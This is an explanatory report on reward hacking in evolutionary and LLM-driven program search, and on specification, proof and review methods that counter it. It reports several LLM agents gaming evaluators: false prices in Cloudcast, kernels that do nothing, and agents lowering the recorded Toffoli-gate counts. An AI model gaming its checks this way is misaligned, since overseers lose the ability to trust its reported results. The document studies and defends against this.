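It is less clear whether better LLMs produce more exploits or fewer. Poudel and colleagues recommend using an LLM that reasons before it answers, because they expect it to be more likely to respect rules that the software doesn't enforce. Ishibashi and colleagues found more exploits with the more capable of their two LLMs:

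| LLM | Could consult past attempts? | Average programs per run | Share that the review judged to be exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% |

The number of programs each LLM wrote can't explain such a large difference. At a rate of 7.8%, the smaller LLM's two runs without past attempts would have contained about 16 exploits. The smaller LLM also did the reviewing, so it might have missed exploits in its own programs. However, its runs without the review produced no impossible scores either, which suggests that it did produce fewer exploits.

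This evidence covers only one task, two LLMs from the same company and two runs per row. It shows that a more capable LLM can produce more exploits, but not that more capable LLMs generally do. The larger LLM may be better at finding any route to a high score, including ones its users didn't want.

### How common is reward hacking?

These stories may not be typical, because people remember and repeat the best ones. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists about digital evolution, received 90, and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone who submitted a chosen story became a co-author of the paper, which gave people a reason to send in striking ones.

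The collection therefore can't show how often reward hacking happens. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs the contributors had, and some of the 32 anecdotes are instead about surprisingly good solutions or similarities with biology. Lehman and colleagues say that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often by producing something other than what they meant to select for. This opinion is based on long experience, but they didn't measure the frequency.

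Published cases may also understate the problem. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat exploits as bugs to fix and leave them out of their papers. Exploits are also easier to notice when the score is absurd. Feldt's controllers got perfect scores suspiciously early, and CacheCraft's programs seemed to discard most of the data with no ill effect. But one of the false-price exploits in Cloudcast raised a system's advantage over independent sampling only from 1.05 to 1.08, which looks like ordinary progress.

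The audit by Oved and colleagues provides better evidence because it covers every run, whether or not anything odd happened. They checked the best program from each run on five tasks:

| Task | What the evaluator allowed | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to an LLM | Answering only 2% of the requests | 22 of 120 |
| Scheduling transactions | Scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
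| Cloudcast | Sending none of the data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Reporting a false price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |

The same three systems, all using GPT-5 mini, produced an exploit as the best program in 18% of runs on one task and in none on two others. The evaluators for those two tasks check that the program's output is valid, which probably explains most of the difference. The nature of the task matters less, since Vesper's programs found exploits in circle packing too. Vesper's evaluator may have been weaker, or its agents may have found exploits because they can read and change files in their workspace.

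The choice of LLM also made some difference. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three scheduling and network tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found no transaction-scheduling exploits, but three of the best Cloudcast programs reported false prices. Their counts are minimums, because they looked only for particular failures and could have missed others.

Even a low rate of exploits can cause trouble if people run a search many times and keep only the best result. Exploits had the top score in 2.5% of the transaction-scheduling runs. If every run independently had that chance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 40 runs produced such an exploit. That exploit would then have the highest score of the 40.

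*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports much higher rates. It studied LLM agents that repeatedly improved their code using scores from public tests, while the researchers kept more realistic tests hidden. The code improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU programs and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

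These figures count any gain that disappears on the hidden tests, so they are not comparable with the audit's. Such gains can come from overfitting, lucky measurements, or deliberate-looking tricks such as a kernel that does nothing. Overfitting and lucky measurements alone would widen the gap in longer searches. The study is good evidence that a rising score often doesn't mean real progress, but it doesn't measure how often programs avoid the task entirely.

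Reward hacking can become less common as a search goes on. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote the code around an LLM agent and kept the versions that earned better grades. The researchers then tested successive agents on writing programs for graphics chips, a task that had not been part of the grade. Later agents hacked their scores less often than earlier ones. The grade had not rewarded this decline, and the researchers could not tell which rewrites caused it.

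## How can a designer specify more closely what is wanted?

GenProg's sorting program could return an empty list because the tests checked only that the output was in order. A fuller specification would have ruled this out. Even for sorting, where everyone agrees on the right answer, a specification needs several conditions.

### A specification for sorting

For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], the condition that no number may be smaller than the one before it rejects an unsorted answer, but it accepts wrong answers such as the empty list, [1, 1, 1, 1] and [5, 6, 7].

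If the designer requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can no longer return the empty list, but it can still return 1, 1, 1, 1. If the designer also requires the output to contain the same values as the input, 1, 1, 1, 1 is excluded, but the program can still return 1, 2, 2, 3, which has an extra 2 in place of a 3. The designer can instead require each value to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with the order condition, this allows only 1, 2, 3, 3.

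The program could still reach this answer in an unacceptable way. For example, it could shuffle the list at random until the list was in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different numbers. So the specification also needs conditions on how the program behaves while it runs.

| Condition | What it newly excludes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | 3, 1, 3, 2 | The empty list |
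| Each value appears as often as in the input | The empty list; 1, 2, 2, 3 | Shuffling until the list is in order |
| The program finishes within one second | Shuffling a long list; sleeping forever | Deleting files |
| The program changes nothing outside its own memory | Deleting files | Failing on lists that nobody tested |

The time limit has to cover elapsed time, since one of GenProg's programs got around a limit on processor time by sleeping.

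The evaluator can check the first two conditions for any list without having the correct output, so it can generate a million random lists and test the program on them.

Even these conditions allow more than one order if the items are records instead of plain numbers. When a program sorts customers by surname, two customers called Smith can appear in either order. Someone who had already sorted the list by first name would probably want to keep that order among the Smiths, but the table doesn't require it.

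Most tasks are harder to describe than sorting. In *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021) discuss several ways for people to specify what they want, including plain language, examples, demonstrations and unfinished programs with gaps to fill. They point out that "average" is ambiguous, because it could mean the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. For 2 and 8, these are 5, 4 and 3.2, so a single example with the answer 5 would show that the user meant the arithmetic mean. A description and an example together can therefore specify a task much more closely than either can alone.

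If a trusted program already exists, the designer can require the new one to give the same outputs. For example, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's chips, and the new circuit had to pass checks that it still worked correctly (Google DeepMind, 2025). This approach suits attempts to make something faster or smaller, but the new program must also copy any mistakes in the old one.

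### Rejecting invalid output before scoring

An output contract is a set of conditions that the evaluator checks before it calculates a score. If a result breaks any of them, the program gets no score and cannot become a parent. CacheCraft added a contract with one condition, a count of returned tokens, after its programs kept everything.

Contracts often take little computation to run. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, the evaluator has to check that no two circles overlap, which takes 325 comparisons, and that each circle stays inside the four sides, which takes another 104. A computer can do this in a tiny fraction of a second.

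The main drawback of a contract is the time the designer needs to think of each condition, and people tend to leave out the ones that seem too obvious to mention. A contract also doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. A sorting program that loses one item in a thousand scores no better than one that returns nothing, so the search has no signal that it is getting close.

### Measures that the search never uses

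Designers can also keep a measure out of selection and use it only to check whether a program is any good. This can expose a problem that nobody thought to forbid.

Suppose a search evolves sorting programs and scores them by their speed on random lists of 1,000 numbers. One candidate splits the list into numbers smaller and larger than its first item, then does the same to each part. It sorts every list correctly and would get an excellent score, because it needs only about 11,000 comparisons on a typical random list. On a list that is already in order, the first item is always the smallest, so each split removes only one number and the program needs 499,500 comparisons. A designer who also timed the program on ordered lists would find that it is about 45 times slower on them.

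Adding ordered lists to the score would fix this problem, but the designer would then need a new held-out measure. Held-out measures also take computing time and can reveal only the kinds of problems they measure.

### A second agent that reads the code

Some exploits are easier to see in a program's code than in its output, so Vesper uses a second LLM agent as a reviewer. After the evaluator has scored a program, the reviewer reads the code and decides whether it addresses the problem or exploits the scoring.

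The reviewer flagged at most 17% of the programs. This is only loosely a detection rate, because Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged programs were exploits or how many exploits the reviewer missed.

The number of exploits the reviewer misses matters a lot, because selection favours whatever gets through. Suppose a run produces 30 exploits, close to the 26 that the reviewer flagged per run when the agents couldn't consult past attempts. If the reviewer catches each one with 90% probability, independently of the others, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets through. That one may then have the highest score in the population. Over a long run, the surviving exploits will also tend to be those that the reviewer has trouble recognising, because it filters out the others.

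Reviewing also uses tokens, and each run was limited to 40 million. When it had no past attempts to consult, the larger of Vesper's two LLMs produced an average of 452 programs per run without the reviewer and 338 with it, a drop of 25%.

In this experiment, the runs without a reviewer did at least as well as the others once Ishibashi and colleagues had discarded every score above 3, a check that takes much less work than a review. But such a limit only catches absurd scores. A false score of 2.64 would have passed and looked like a new record.

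It makes sense to use a contract for every property that ordinary code can check and keep the reviewer for exploits that nobody anticipated. The contract should run somewhere that the agents can't reach. Vesper's agents work in a copy of a repository that contains both the program and the evaluation code.

### Turning each failure into a test

A contract checks the outputs a program produces when it runs. A tool called a solver can sometimes check a formal condition, one written in logic or mathematics, for every possible input at once.

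The designer doesn't need to know the answer to write such a condition. In the football league problem, when a new team joins a league of n teams, it plays each of them twice, which adds 2n matches. If f(n) is the number of matches, then

f(1) = 0, and f(n + 1) = f(n) + 2n for every n

The long formula that gave the right answers for one to four teams breaks this condition at n = 4. It gives 12 matches for four teams, so it should give 12 + 8 = 20 for five, but it gives 44. The formula n × (n − 1) satisfies the condition for every n.

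An input that breaks the condition is called a counterexample. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the standard way of using counterexamples to build programs:

1. Find a program that satisfies the condition on a small set of inputs.
2. Ask the solver whether any input at all breaks the condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the set and go back to step 1.
4. If there is none, stop, because the program is correct for every input.

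Genetic programming can do the first step. *Second-Order Propositional Satisfiability* (2014) runs it alongside two exhaustive search methods and sets a program's fitness to the number of collected inputs on which it satisfies the condition. Each new input is one that an earlier candidate failed, so the score becomes stricter as the search goes on.

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, used a similar method to evolve a program that finds the average of two whole numbers, rounded down. This is harder than it sounds, because the sum of the two numbers may be too big for the space the computer uses to store it. With 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, their three successive programs behave like this:

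| Program | A counterexample | Its answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers, then halve the sum | 200 and 100 | 22 | 150 |
| Halve each number, then add the halves | 3 and 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Add (X and Y) to half of (X xor Y) | None | | |

In the first program, the sum of 300 wraps around to 44, and half of that is 22. The second program avoids the overflow but loses a half from each odd number. In the last program, "X and Y" keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, and "X xor Y" keeps those that are 1 in exactly one. A 1 in both numbers counts twice in the sum and so once in the average, while a 1 in only one number counts half.

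Ordinary tests would probably have caught both mistakes, because the first program fails for about half of all pairs of 8-bit numbers and the second for a quarter. The solver goes further by showing that the last program has no counterexample. It would also find a mistake that affected only one pair in a billion, which random tests would almost certainly miss.

A solver's verdict gives the search little guidance by itself, because nearly every early candidate is wrong. Katz and Peled therefore distinguish programs that are wrong for every input, right for some, and right for all. They also run each candidate on the collected counterexamples, which is faster than calling the solver and shows whether a program is improving.

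Katz and Peled used a related tool, a model checker, to evolve rules that stop two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. A model checker explores every state that a small system can reach. The condition "never both at once" has the same weakness as "the output is in order", because a rule that never lets either process in satisfies it. Katz and Peled therefore added conditions that a process must get its turn if it is the only one asking, and that neither process may wait forever. Many runs first found rules under which one process could wait forever. One of these rules then evolved into one similar to Dekker's algorithm, a classic solution. Later runs found two rules that Katz and Peled say may be simpler than another well-known solution.

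Sorting is an example of a problem these methods can't fully handle. The solver-based version handles only programs without loops, and a model checker can test a sorting program on lists of a fixed length but generally can't prove that it works for every length. For such problems, Katz and Peled accept a program once it has passed enough checks. They also evolve the test cases, which earn a high fitness when they make a program fail. This method found an error in a published protocol for coordinating processes, and then a correction to the faulty line. But failing to find a counterexample is evidence, not proof, that a program is correct. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) makes the same distinction for counterexample-driven methods generally, noting that the checker doesn't have to be able to declare a program correct.

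Katz and Peled report the programs they found but not how often their runs succeeded, so the reliability of their method is hard to judge. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) reports a larger test, on 12 models of control-system components from Lockheed Martin with 94 requirements. The search evolved assumptions about a component's surroundings, such as a limit on one of its inputs, under which the component would meet a requirement. A solver-based checker then tested each assumption exhaustively. This method found many more valid assumptions than the alternatives did. The result is encouraging, but an assumption is a single logical condition, usually much simpler than a whole program.

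### Quantum programs with proofs

Many quantum programs can't be tested, because ordinary computers can't simulate them and today's quantum computers are too small to run them. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a search that relies on proofs instead. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Gemini 4 write each program with a proof that it was correct and a proof of the resources it would need to run. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, verified both proofs.

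For each problem, the researchers wrote a Lean file that stated what had to be true and left gaps for the program and the proofs. One problem was to simulate how hydrogen fuel slows a fast-moving particle, which matters for nuclear fusion. The program had to be accurate to within a stated error for every physically possible state of the electrons. It also had to return its spare qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, to zero.

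The agents could edit files in their workspace, so they could have made a theorem easier or added a convenient assumption. An external verifier therefore checked each submission in a clean environment against a frozen copy of the specification. It confirmed that the theorems and definitions were unchanged, that the proofs used only Lean's standard axioms, and that the proved cost matched the claimed one.

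For most programs, resource use was measured by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is demanding to run on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating arcsin, a common subroutine | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Slowing of a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
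| A light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

A program could lower this measure by using far fewer gates but somewhat more qubits, which might not suit a real machine. However, the programs for all three scientific simulations used fewer of both. For the enzyme, Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that the number of qubits fell from 481 to 333.

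The largest reduction in the table, for arcsin, had little to do with proof. Arcsin is unusual in having some quantum programs that are easy to simulate, so the agents began with those and checked them with ordinary tests. This brought the cost down to about 498,000. Switching to proofs, which also allowed programs that are hard to simulate, reduced it by a further 26%. Shirobokov and colleagues also note that a recent improvement to one part of the earlier method could lower that method's cost to as little as a third, which would make the reduction roughly 100-fold. The three simulations are better evidence for the value of proofs, because nobody could have tested those programs.

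The search is not evolutionary in the sense used here, because no rule selected parents from a population and produced the next generation from them. Shirobokov and colleagues contrast it with systems like AlphaEvolve that run a single search loop. They let each researcher organise a team of agents as they liked, and the teams shared results on a wiki and discussed ideas in online conferences every four hours. The process did resemble evolution in that the wiki kept the best verified program for each problem, new teams could start from it, and a replacement normally had to use at least 5% fewer resources. The verifier doesn't depend on how the agents found a program, so an evolutionary search could use the same kind of check.

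### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the condition somebody wrote down. GenProg's faulty program always returns an empty list, and an empty list is in order, so Lean would accept a proof that the program's output is in order.

The quantum project had similar problems. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, another resource-intensive operation, and lowered the recorded count without improving the circuit. The verifier could not detect this because the proofs were valid, so the researchers and their agents had to notice the loophole and revise the specification.

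A condition can also be too strict. For the light-driven reaction, the specification required the right behaviour for every input state, including states that break the laws electrons obey, because the earlier program used for comparison met that standard. The fusion specification covered only states that can occur. The agents' biggest improvement in the fusion case cut the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, partly by using the fact that at most two electrons can be at the same point. They could not have used that fact if the program had also had to work for impossible states.

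A proof that a long program meets its specification saves people from having to read the program to check, but someone who understands the physics still has to read the specification very carefully. The proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as how to arrange the qubits on a real chip.

### Finding out what one wants

All these methods depend on the designer knowing what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, suggests that even experts often learn this only by running the search.

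Google DeepMind researchers spent nine months developing a web interface with experts inside the company, then gave it to 11 professors and senior researchers from universities in the United States and Europe, some of whom rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, the participants could run as many experiments as they liked on their own problems for three months, and they ran about 209 each on average. The researchers recorded every set-up, followed a discussion channel that the participants shared with AlphaEvolve's developers, and interviewed participants after three or four weeks. Two researchers independently looked for recurring themes in the interviews and messages.

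An assistant in the interface turned a short description into a full set-up, with a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. Most participants began with a rough description and expected to correct it. One deliberately didn't think about the description for long, because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guess. Another participant's work on a single problem began with a series of short runs, each stopped and adjusted, and ended with runs lasting several days.

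In one conversation, a failed run led a participant to consider changing the goal. The participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The search easily found a solution with a certain number of cuts but then stalled, because the score didn't show whether a new attempt was any closer to using one fewer. The participant asked about giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A developer suggested allowing incomplete solutions with a high penalty for each missed edge.

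The size of the penalty determines whether an incomplete answer can beat a complete one. Suppose the score is the number of cuts plus a penalty for each missed edge, and lower is better. With a penalty of 0.1, five cuts that miss four edges score 5.4 and beat six cuts that miss none. With any penalty above 1, six cuts that miss none beat five that miss any, but the search can still favor missing two edges over missing four. The participant started with a clear mathematical question but still had to decide how much an almost-correct answer was worth.

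Before a long run, participants could try their set-up in a quick test, and a critique agent checked it for known weaknesses. The agent's prompt listed the exploits that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before. According to the study, the agent was effective at spotting these common patterns before the search began. Exploits still appeared often during the runs, and one participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The researchers did not count how many problems the agent caught or missed, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their tools is limited. An agent that works from a list of past exploits will probably do worst on new ones.

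Participants judged runs by mathematical objects and pictures instead of code, partly because the programs were long. A run could also generate tens of thousands of programs, and some participants weren't programmers. The participants were experts on the objects, which were usually what they wanted. They also looked at the graph of scores to see whether the gains were too small to mean anything, and sometimes let a run continue to see whether a simpler solution would appear.

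The study has no comparison group, and its participants had free computing time and direct help from AlphaEvolve's developers. People who pay for each run may plan more carefully and experiment less. The study's findings are most convincing as a description of how specialists work when trying an idea costs them almost nothing.

Judging by pictures is a sensible way to decide which runs deserve attention, but a weak check on whether a result is valid, because two circles that overlap by a millionth of their width look as though they are just touching.

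## When is an outcome nobody specified a discovery?

A score defines success but not how to achieve it. FunSearch evolved c12, which opens a new bin while an old one still has room and uses fewer bins as a result. A program evolved by GenProg returns an empty list. Both programs scored well by doing something their designers had not planned, so being unplanned isn't enough to distinguish a discovery from an exploit.

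It is more useful to ask whether the result meets the intended outcome, whether it survives a check that doesn't rely on the original evaluator, and whether it holds outside the scored cases. Here is how four results from earlier sections do:

| Result | Intended outcome? | Independent check? | Outside the scored cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg's empty list | No | Fails when someone compares output with input | No |
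| c14, for packing bins | Yes, for one kind of list | Passes | No, it more than doubles the bins needed |
| c12, for packing bins | Yes | Passes | Partly, but it loses to BestFit on short lists |
| The 512-point cap set | Yes | Passes | Does not apply |

Checking the cap set requires no new cases because it is a single object. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a short program can go through all 130,816 pairs of points in the set and confirm that none of the third points is also in the set.

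The check must not share the evaluator's mistake, so simply rerunning the Cloudcast plans that contained false prices would not count.

### Kakeya sets

One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results passes all of these tests. It concerns sets of points in a three-dimensional grid with p positions along each axis, where p is prime and each axis wraps around. A line starts at a point and repeats a fixed step until it returns to the start. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be.

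Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode and scored each program on the sets it built for many large primes. One of the constructions works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It needs at most this many points:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

That is 53 of the 125 points for p = 5, and 697 of the 2,197 points for p = 13.

The score covered only a finite list of primes, so the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system. Deep Think derived the formula for the size and a proof that the construction works. The researchers compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes. AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, then turned Deep Think's argument into a proof that a computer could check. The result covers infinitely many primes and no longer depends on the evaluator.

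The improvement is small. The best earlier construction had the same p³ and p² terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the part that grows no faster than p.

The four-dimensional case was harder to check. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof, and it gave no exact size to compare with the computed ones. The researchers had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. They also found that the four-dimensional construction matched a published one everywhere except in a three-dimensional slice of the grid. They had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction, although it may have been in the LLM's training data.

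### Nikodym sets

For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The aim is again to make the set as small as possible.

AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions inspired a paper by Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, records what each system and person contributed:

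| Idea | Points left out, roughly | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve: remove eight curved surfaces | 8p² | Suggested by computed cases |
| Deep Think: remove more surfaces of this kind | 2p² log p | Heuristic argument |
| People: remove points at random | 2p² log p | Proved |
| People: remove only quadratic surfaces | 2.89p² log p | Heuristic argument, left as a conjecture |
| Tao: combine quadratic surfaces with random changes | 2.44p² log p | Proved |

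A close reading of Deep Think's analysis led to the step to quadratic surfaces. A line stays in the set only if it misses every removed surface. Deep Think estimated that a line misses a typical complicated surface with probability about 37%. For quadratic surfaces the probability is 50%, the highest possible.

This matters because about p² lines pass through each point, and at least one must remain. For p near 1,000, that is about a million lines. If each removal leaves 37% of the remaining lines, about 14 removals reduce the number to one. If each leaves half, it takes about 20, so the construction can leave out more surfaces.

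Deep Think also found a flaw in this plan. A line that meets a quadratic surface usually meets it twice, so almost every line through a point on a removed surface contains a second missing point. Tao dealt with this by adding some random points back, then adding whole lines for the few points that still had no line free of other missing points. None of these changes came from an AI system, and Tao describes the final proofs as completely human-generated.

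AlphaEvolve's construction was thus a good lead that needed further work. Tao's theorem keeps the idea of removing simple surfaces but not the surfaces AlphaEvolve chose.

Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions for two-dimensional grids whose size is a square number. When Georgiev and colleagues told it how small a set was possible, but not how to build one, it immediately did better and eventually reached that size. Deep Think verified one of these constructions and Tao wrote a proof. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer then pointed out that it was a special case of a known construction. AlphaEvolve's construction achieves the intended outcome and has a general proof, but it isn't new, and only someone who knew the literature could tell.

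### A perfect score is not a theorem

In *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on problems where a perfect score still left most of the mathematics to do.

One was the graph reconstruction conjecture. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges. For each point, a card shows the graph that remains, without labels, after that point and its edges are deleted. The conjecture is that the full set of cards always determines the original graph if it has at least three points.

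AlphaEvolve evolved a program that rebuilt all 896 test graphs of one type, planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. The program first counts edges. Each edge is missing from exactly two cards, so for n points

number of edges = total edges on all cards ÷ (n − 2)

A square has four points, and each of its cards shows two edges, so the formula gives 8 ÷ 2 = 4 edges. The program then takes the card for the point with the fewest edges and tries every way to reconnect that point. A planar graph has a point with at most five edges, so even with 26 points there are at most 53,130 ways to try. The program accepts a graph if its cards match the given ones exactly.

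This is a good algorithm, but its final check assumes much of the conjecture. Suppose two different graphs had identical cards, which would disprove the conjecture. The program could return the wrong graph and still pass its own check. It would also get a full score from the evaluator, which scored programs on matching cards, edge counts and the number of edges at each point.

Bérczi calls the result a conjecture and says the mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the mathematics, turn the evolved code into a general statement, and prove it. Designing the score took about ten runs per problem, partly to close loopholes. For example, an early evaluator compared cards using a quick fingerprint that different graphs can share, so Bérczi replaced it with an exact comparison. The evaluator also shuffled the labels on every card so that programs couldn't use them as clues.

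A second problem shows why success on test cases can mislead even when the evaluator works. A Latin square of order n is an n × n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column. The square is even if sorting each row and column separately takes an even number of swaps in total, and odd otherwise. The Alon–Tarsi conjecture is that when n is even, the numbers of even and odd squares differ.

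AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that pairs even squares with odd ones. Bérczi hoped that the few squares left over would be all even or all odd, because the numbers of even and odd squares would then have to differ. In the first experiment, the leftovers in the test set were all of one kind for each order. But four of the five orders had only one leftover square, so the result was guaranteed for those four.

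In the last experiment, the rule switched every test square of orders 12, 14 and 26 from even to odd or from odd to even. If it worked for all squares, there would be as many even squares as odd ones, and the conjecture would be false. But mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for orders 12 and 14, so the rule must fail on some squares of those orders that the test set didn't include.

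### Tierra

Some researchers give evolution no target. Tierra, the system of self-copying programs from the first section, is the classic example. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) specified the rules of Tierra's world in detail but not what should evolve in it.

Ray designed a language of 32 instructions, a shared memory that holds 60,000 instructions, and an 80-instruction ancestor program that copies itself. Every program gets slices of processor time. Once the memory is about 80% full, the system removes programs, usually the oldest or those that have made the most errors. Random bit changes provide variation. Programs can read and run each other's code but can't overwrite it.

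Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray explains how a single changed bit can create one. The ancestor uses short markers to find its end and its copying routine. The mutation turns the copying routine's marker, near instruction 42, into the end marker. The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 into its child.

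The child has no copying routine, but when it calls one, the system searches the surrounding memory for a matching marker. If a complete program is close enough, the child runs that program's routine and copies itself.

Other programs then evolved that parasites could not use, and then a 51-instruction parasite that got around this resistance. Some programs took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their copying routine, and from then on the parasite copied them. This drove the parasites extinct. Later, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only beside similar neighbours, followed by 27-instruction cheats that exploited this cooperation.

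Ray wanted to see diverse organisms arise and interact, so the 45-instruction parasite was one of his best results. The same code would have been an exploit if he had wanted the shortest program that could copy itself, because it can't copy itself alone.

What happened in Ray's runs varied less than when it happened. In the long runs, where the rules favoured neither small nor large programs, most programs at first stayed near 80 instructions long. The population then shifted to programs of 400 to 800 instructions within one or two million instructions of processor time. This happened after 178 million instructions in one run and 1.44 billion in another. Other outcomes appeared only once, such as programs that stopped marking their end and instead found their middle, then doubled its distance from the start to get their length.

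### Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Sakana AI and MIT, measured the agreement between runs. It used an LLM to evolve warriors, the programs that compete in the 1984 programming game Core War. Warriors share a circular memory, and each tries to make the others execute an instruction that stops them.

The score rewards surviving and outlasting opponents. At each time step, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points equally. If one of two warriors stops the other halfway through a battle, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. If both survive to the end, each gets 1.

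The researchers influenced the warriors' tactics without prescribing them. Their prompt included several classic warriors as examples. The search also kept the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes, which preserved a variety of approaches. One evolved warrior copied itself and scattered lethal instructions through the memory. The strongest warriors tended to start many processes, probably because an opponent has to stop them all.

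The choice of opponents mattered a great deal. In one experiment, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior did so against only 27.9% on average. The warriors had overfitted to their opponents, just as programs can overfit to a test set.

In the main experiment, each new warrior had to fight the winners of all earlier rounds. The warriors gradually became better against human-written opponents they had not faced before, and one beat about 80% of them. Facing only the latest winner produced more cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With such cycles, a search can keep producing new winners without getting much better. Facing up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

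Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment 96 times with different starting warriors. They described each evolved warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors. Over the rounds, these scores became more similar across runs, but the code did not. This convergence was weak, and they could detect it only by combining many runs.

The researchers suggest that the runs tend towards one general-purpose behaviour. This is plausible, but two warriors can get similar results while fighting differently. The runs may also have converged because their opponents did. Each run began against a different human-written warrior, but after several rounds the same LLM had written nearly all the opponents.

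Even here, the evaluator had loopholes. Some LLM-written warriors made numbers grow astronomically large, and the researchers had to modify the simulator to handle them.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search gives up the target in a different way, by scoring candidates on how much their behaviour differs from what the search has already produced. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested it on simulated robots in mazes. They evolved neural networks rather than programs to control the robots, but the loop of variation, scoring and selection is the same.

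An ordinary fitness function would reward a robot for finishing close to the goal. In a maze with a dead end beside the goal, this favours robots that get stuck there, because the correct route first leads away. Novelty search instead rewards a robot for finishing somewhere new:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points

The comparison covers the current population and an archive of earlier robots whose behaviour was unusual at the time. With k = 3, a robot in a crowded dead end might have neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, giving it a novelty of 2. A robot in an empty corridor, with neighbours at 20, 25 and 30, would have a novelty of 25 and be much more likely to become a parent.

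| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium: successful runs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium: average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard: successful runs | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed: successful runs | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress was no better than selecting parents at random. The Avida experiments suggest something similar, since EQU never evolved when it was the only function rewarded. But novelty search lost most of its advantage when the researchers removed two outer walls. A robot could then always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

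A designer using novelty search still has to specify which differences count and how to recognise a solution. With each robot described only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different places can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated useful new positions as old ones.

### Giving up control

Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that searching without explicit objectives could greatly expand what genetic programming can reach. The maze results support this for problems where the number of possible behaviours is limited and a computer can recognise success immediately. Most programming tasks look more like the maze without outer walls, because a program can behave in countless new ways that are useless. Removing the objective doesn't guarantee endless variety either.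 *Abandoning Objectives* notes that Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggle to produce anything new.

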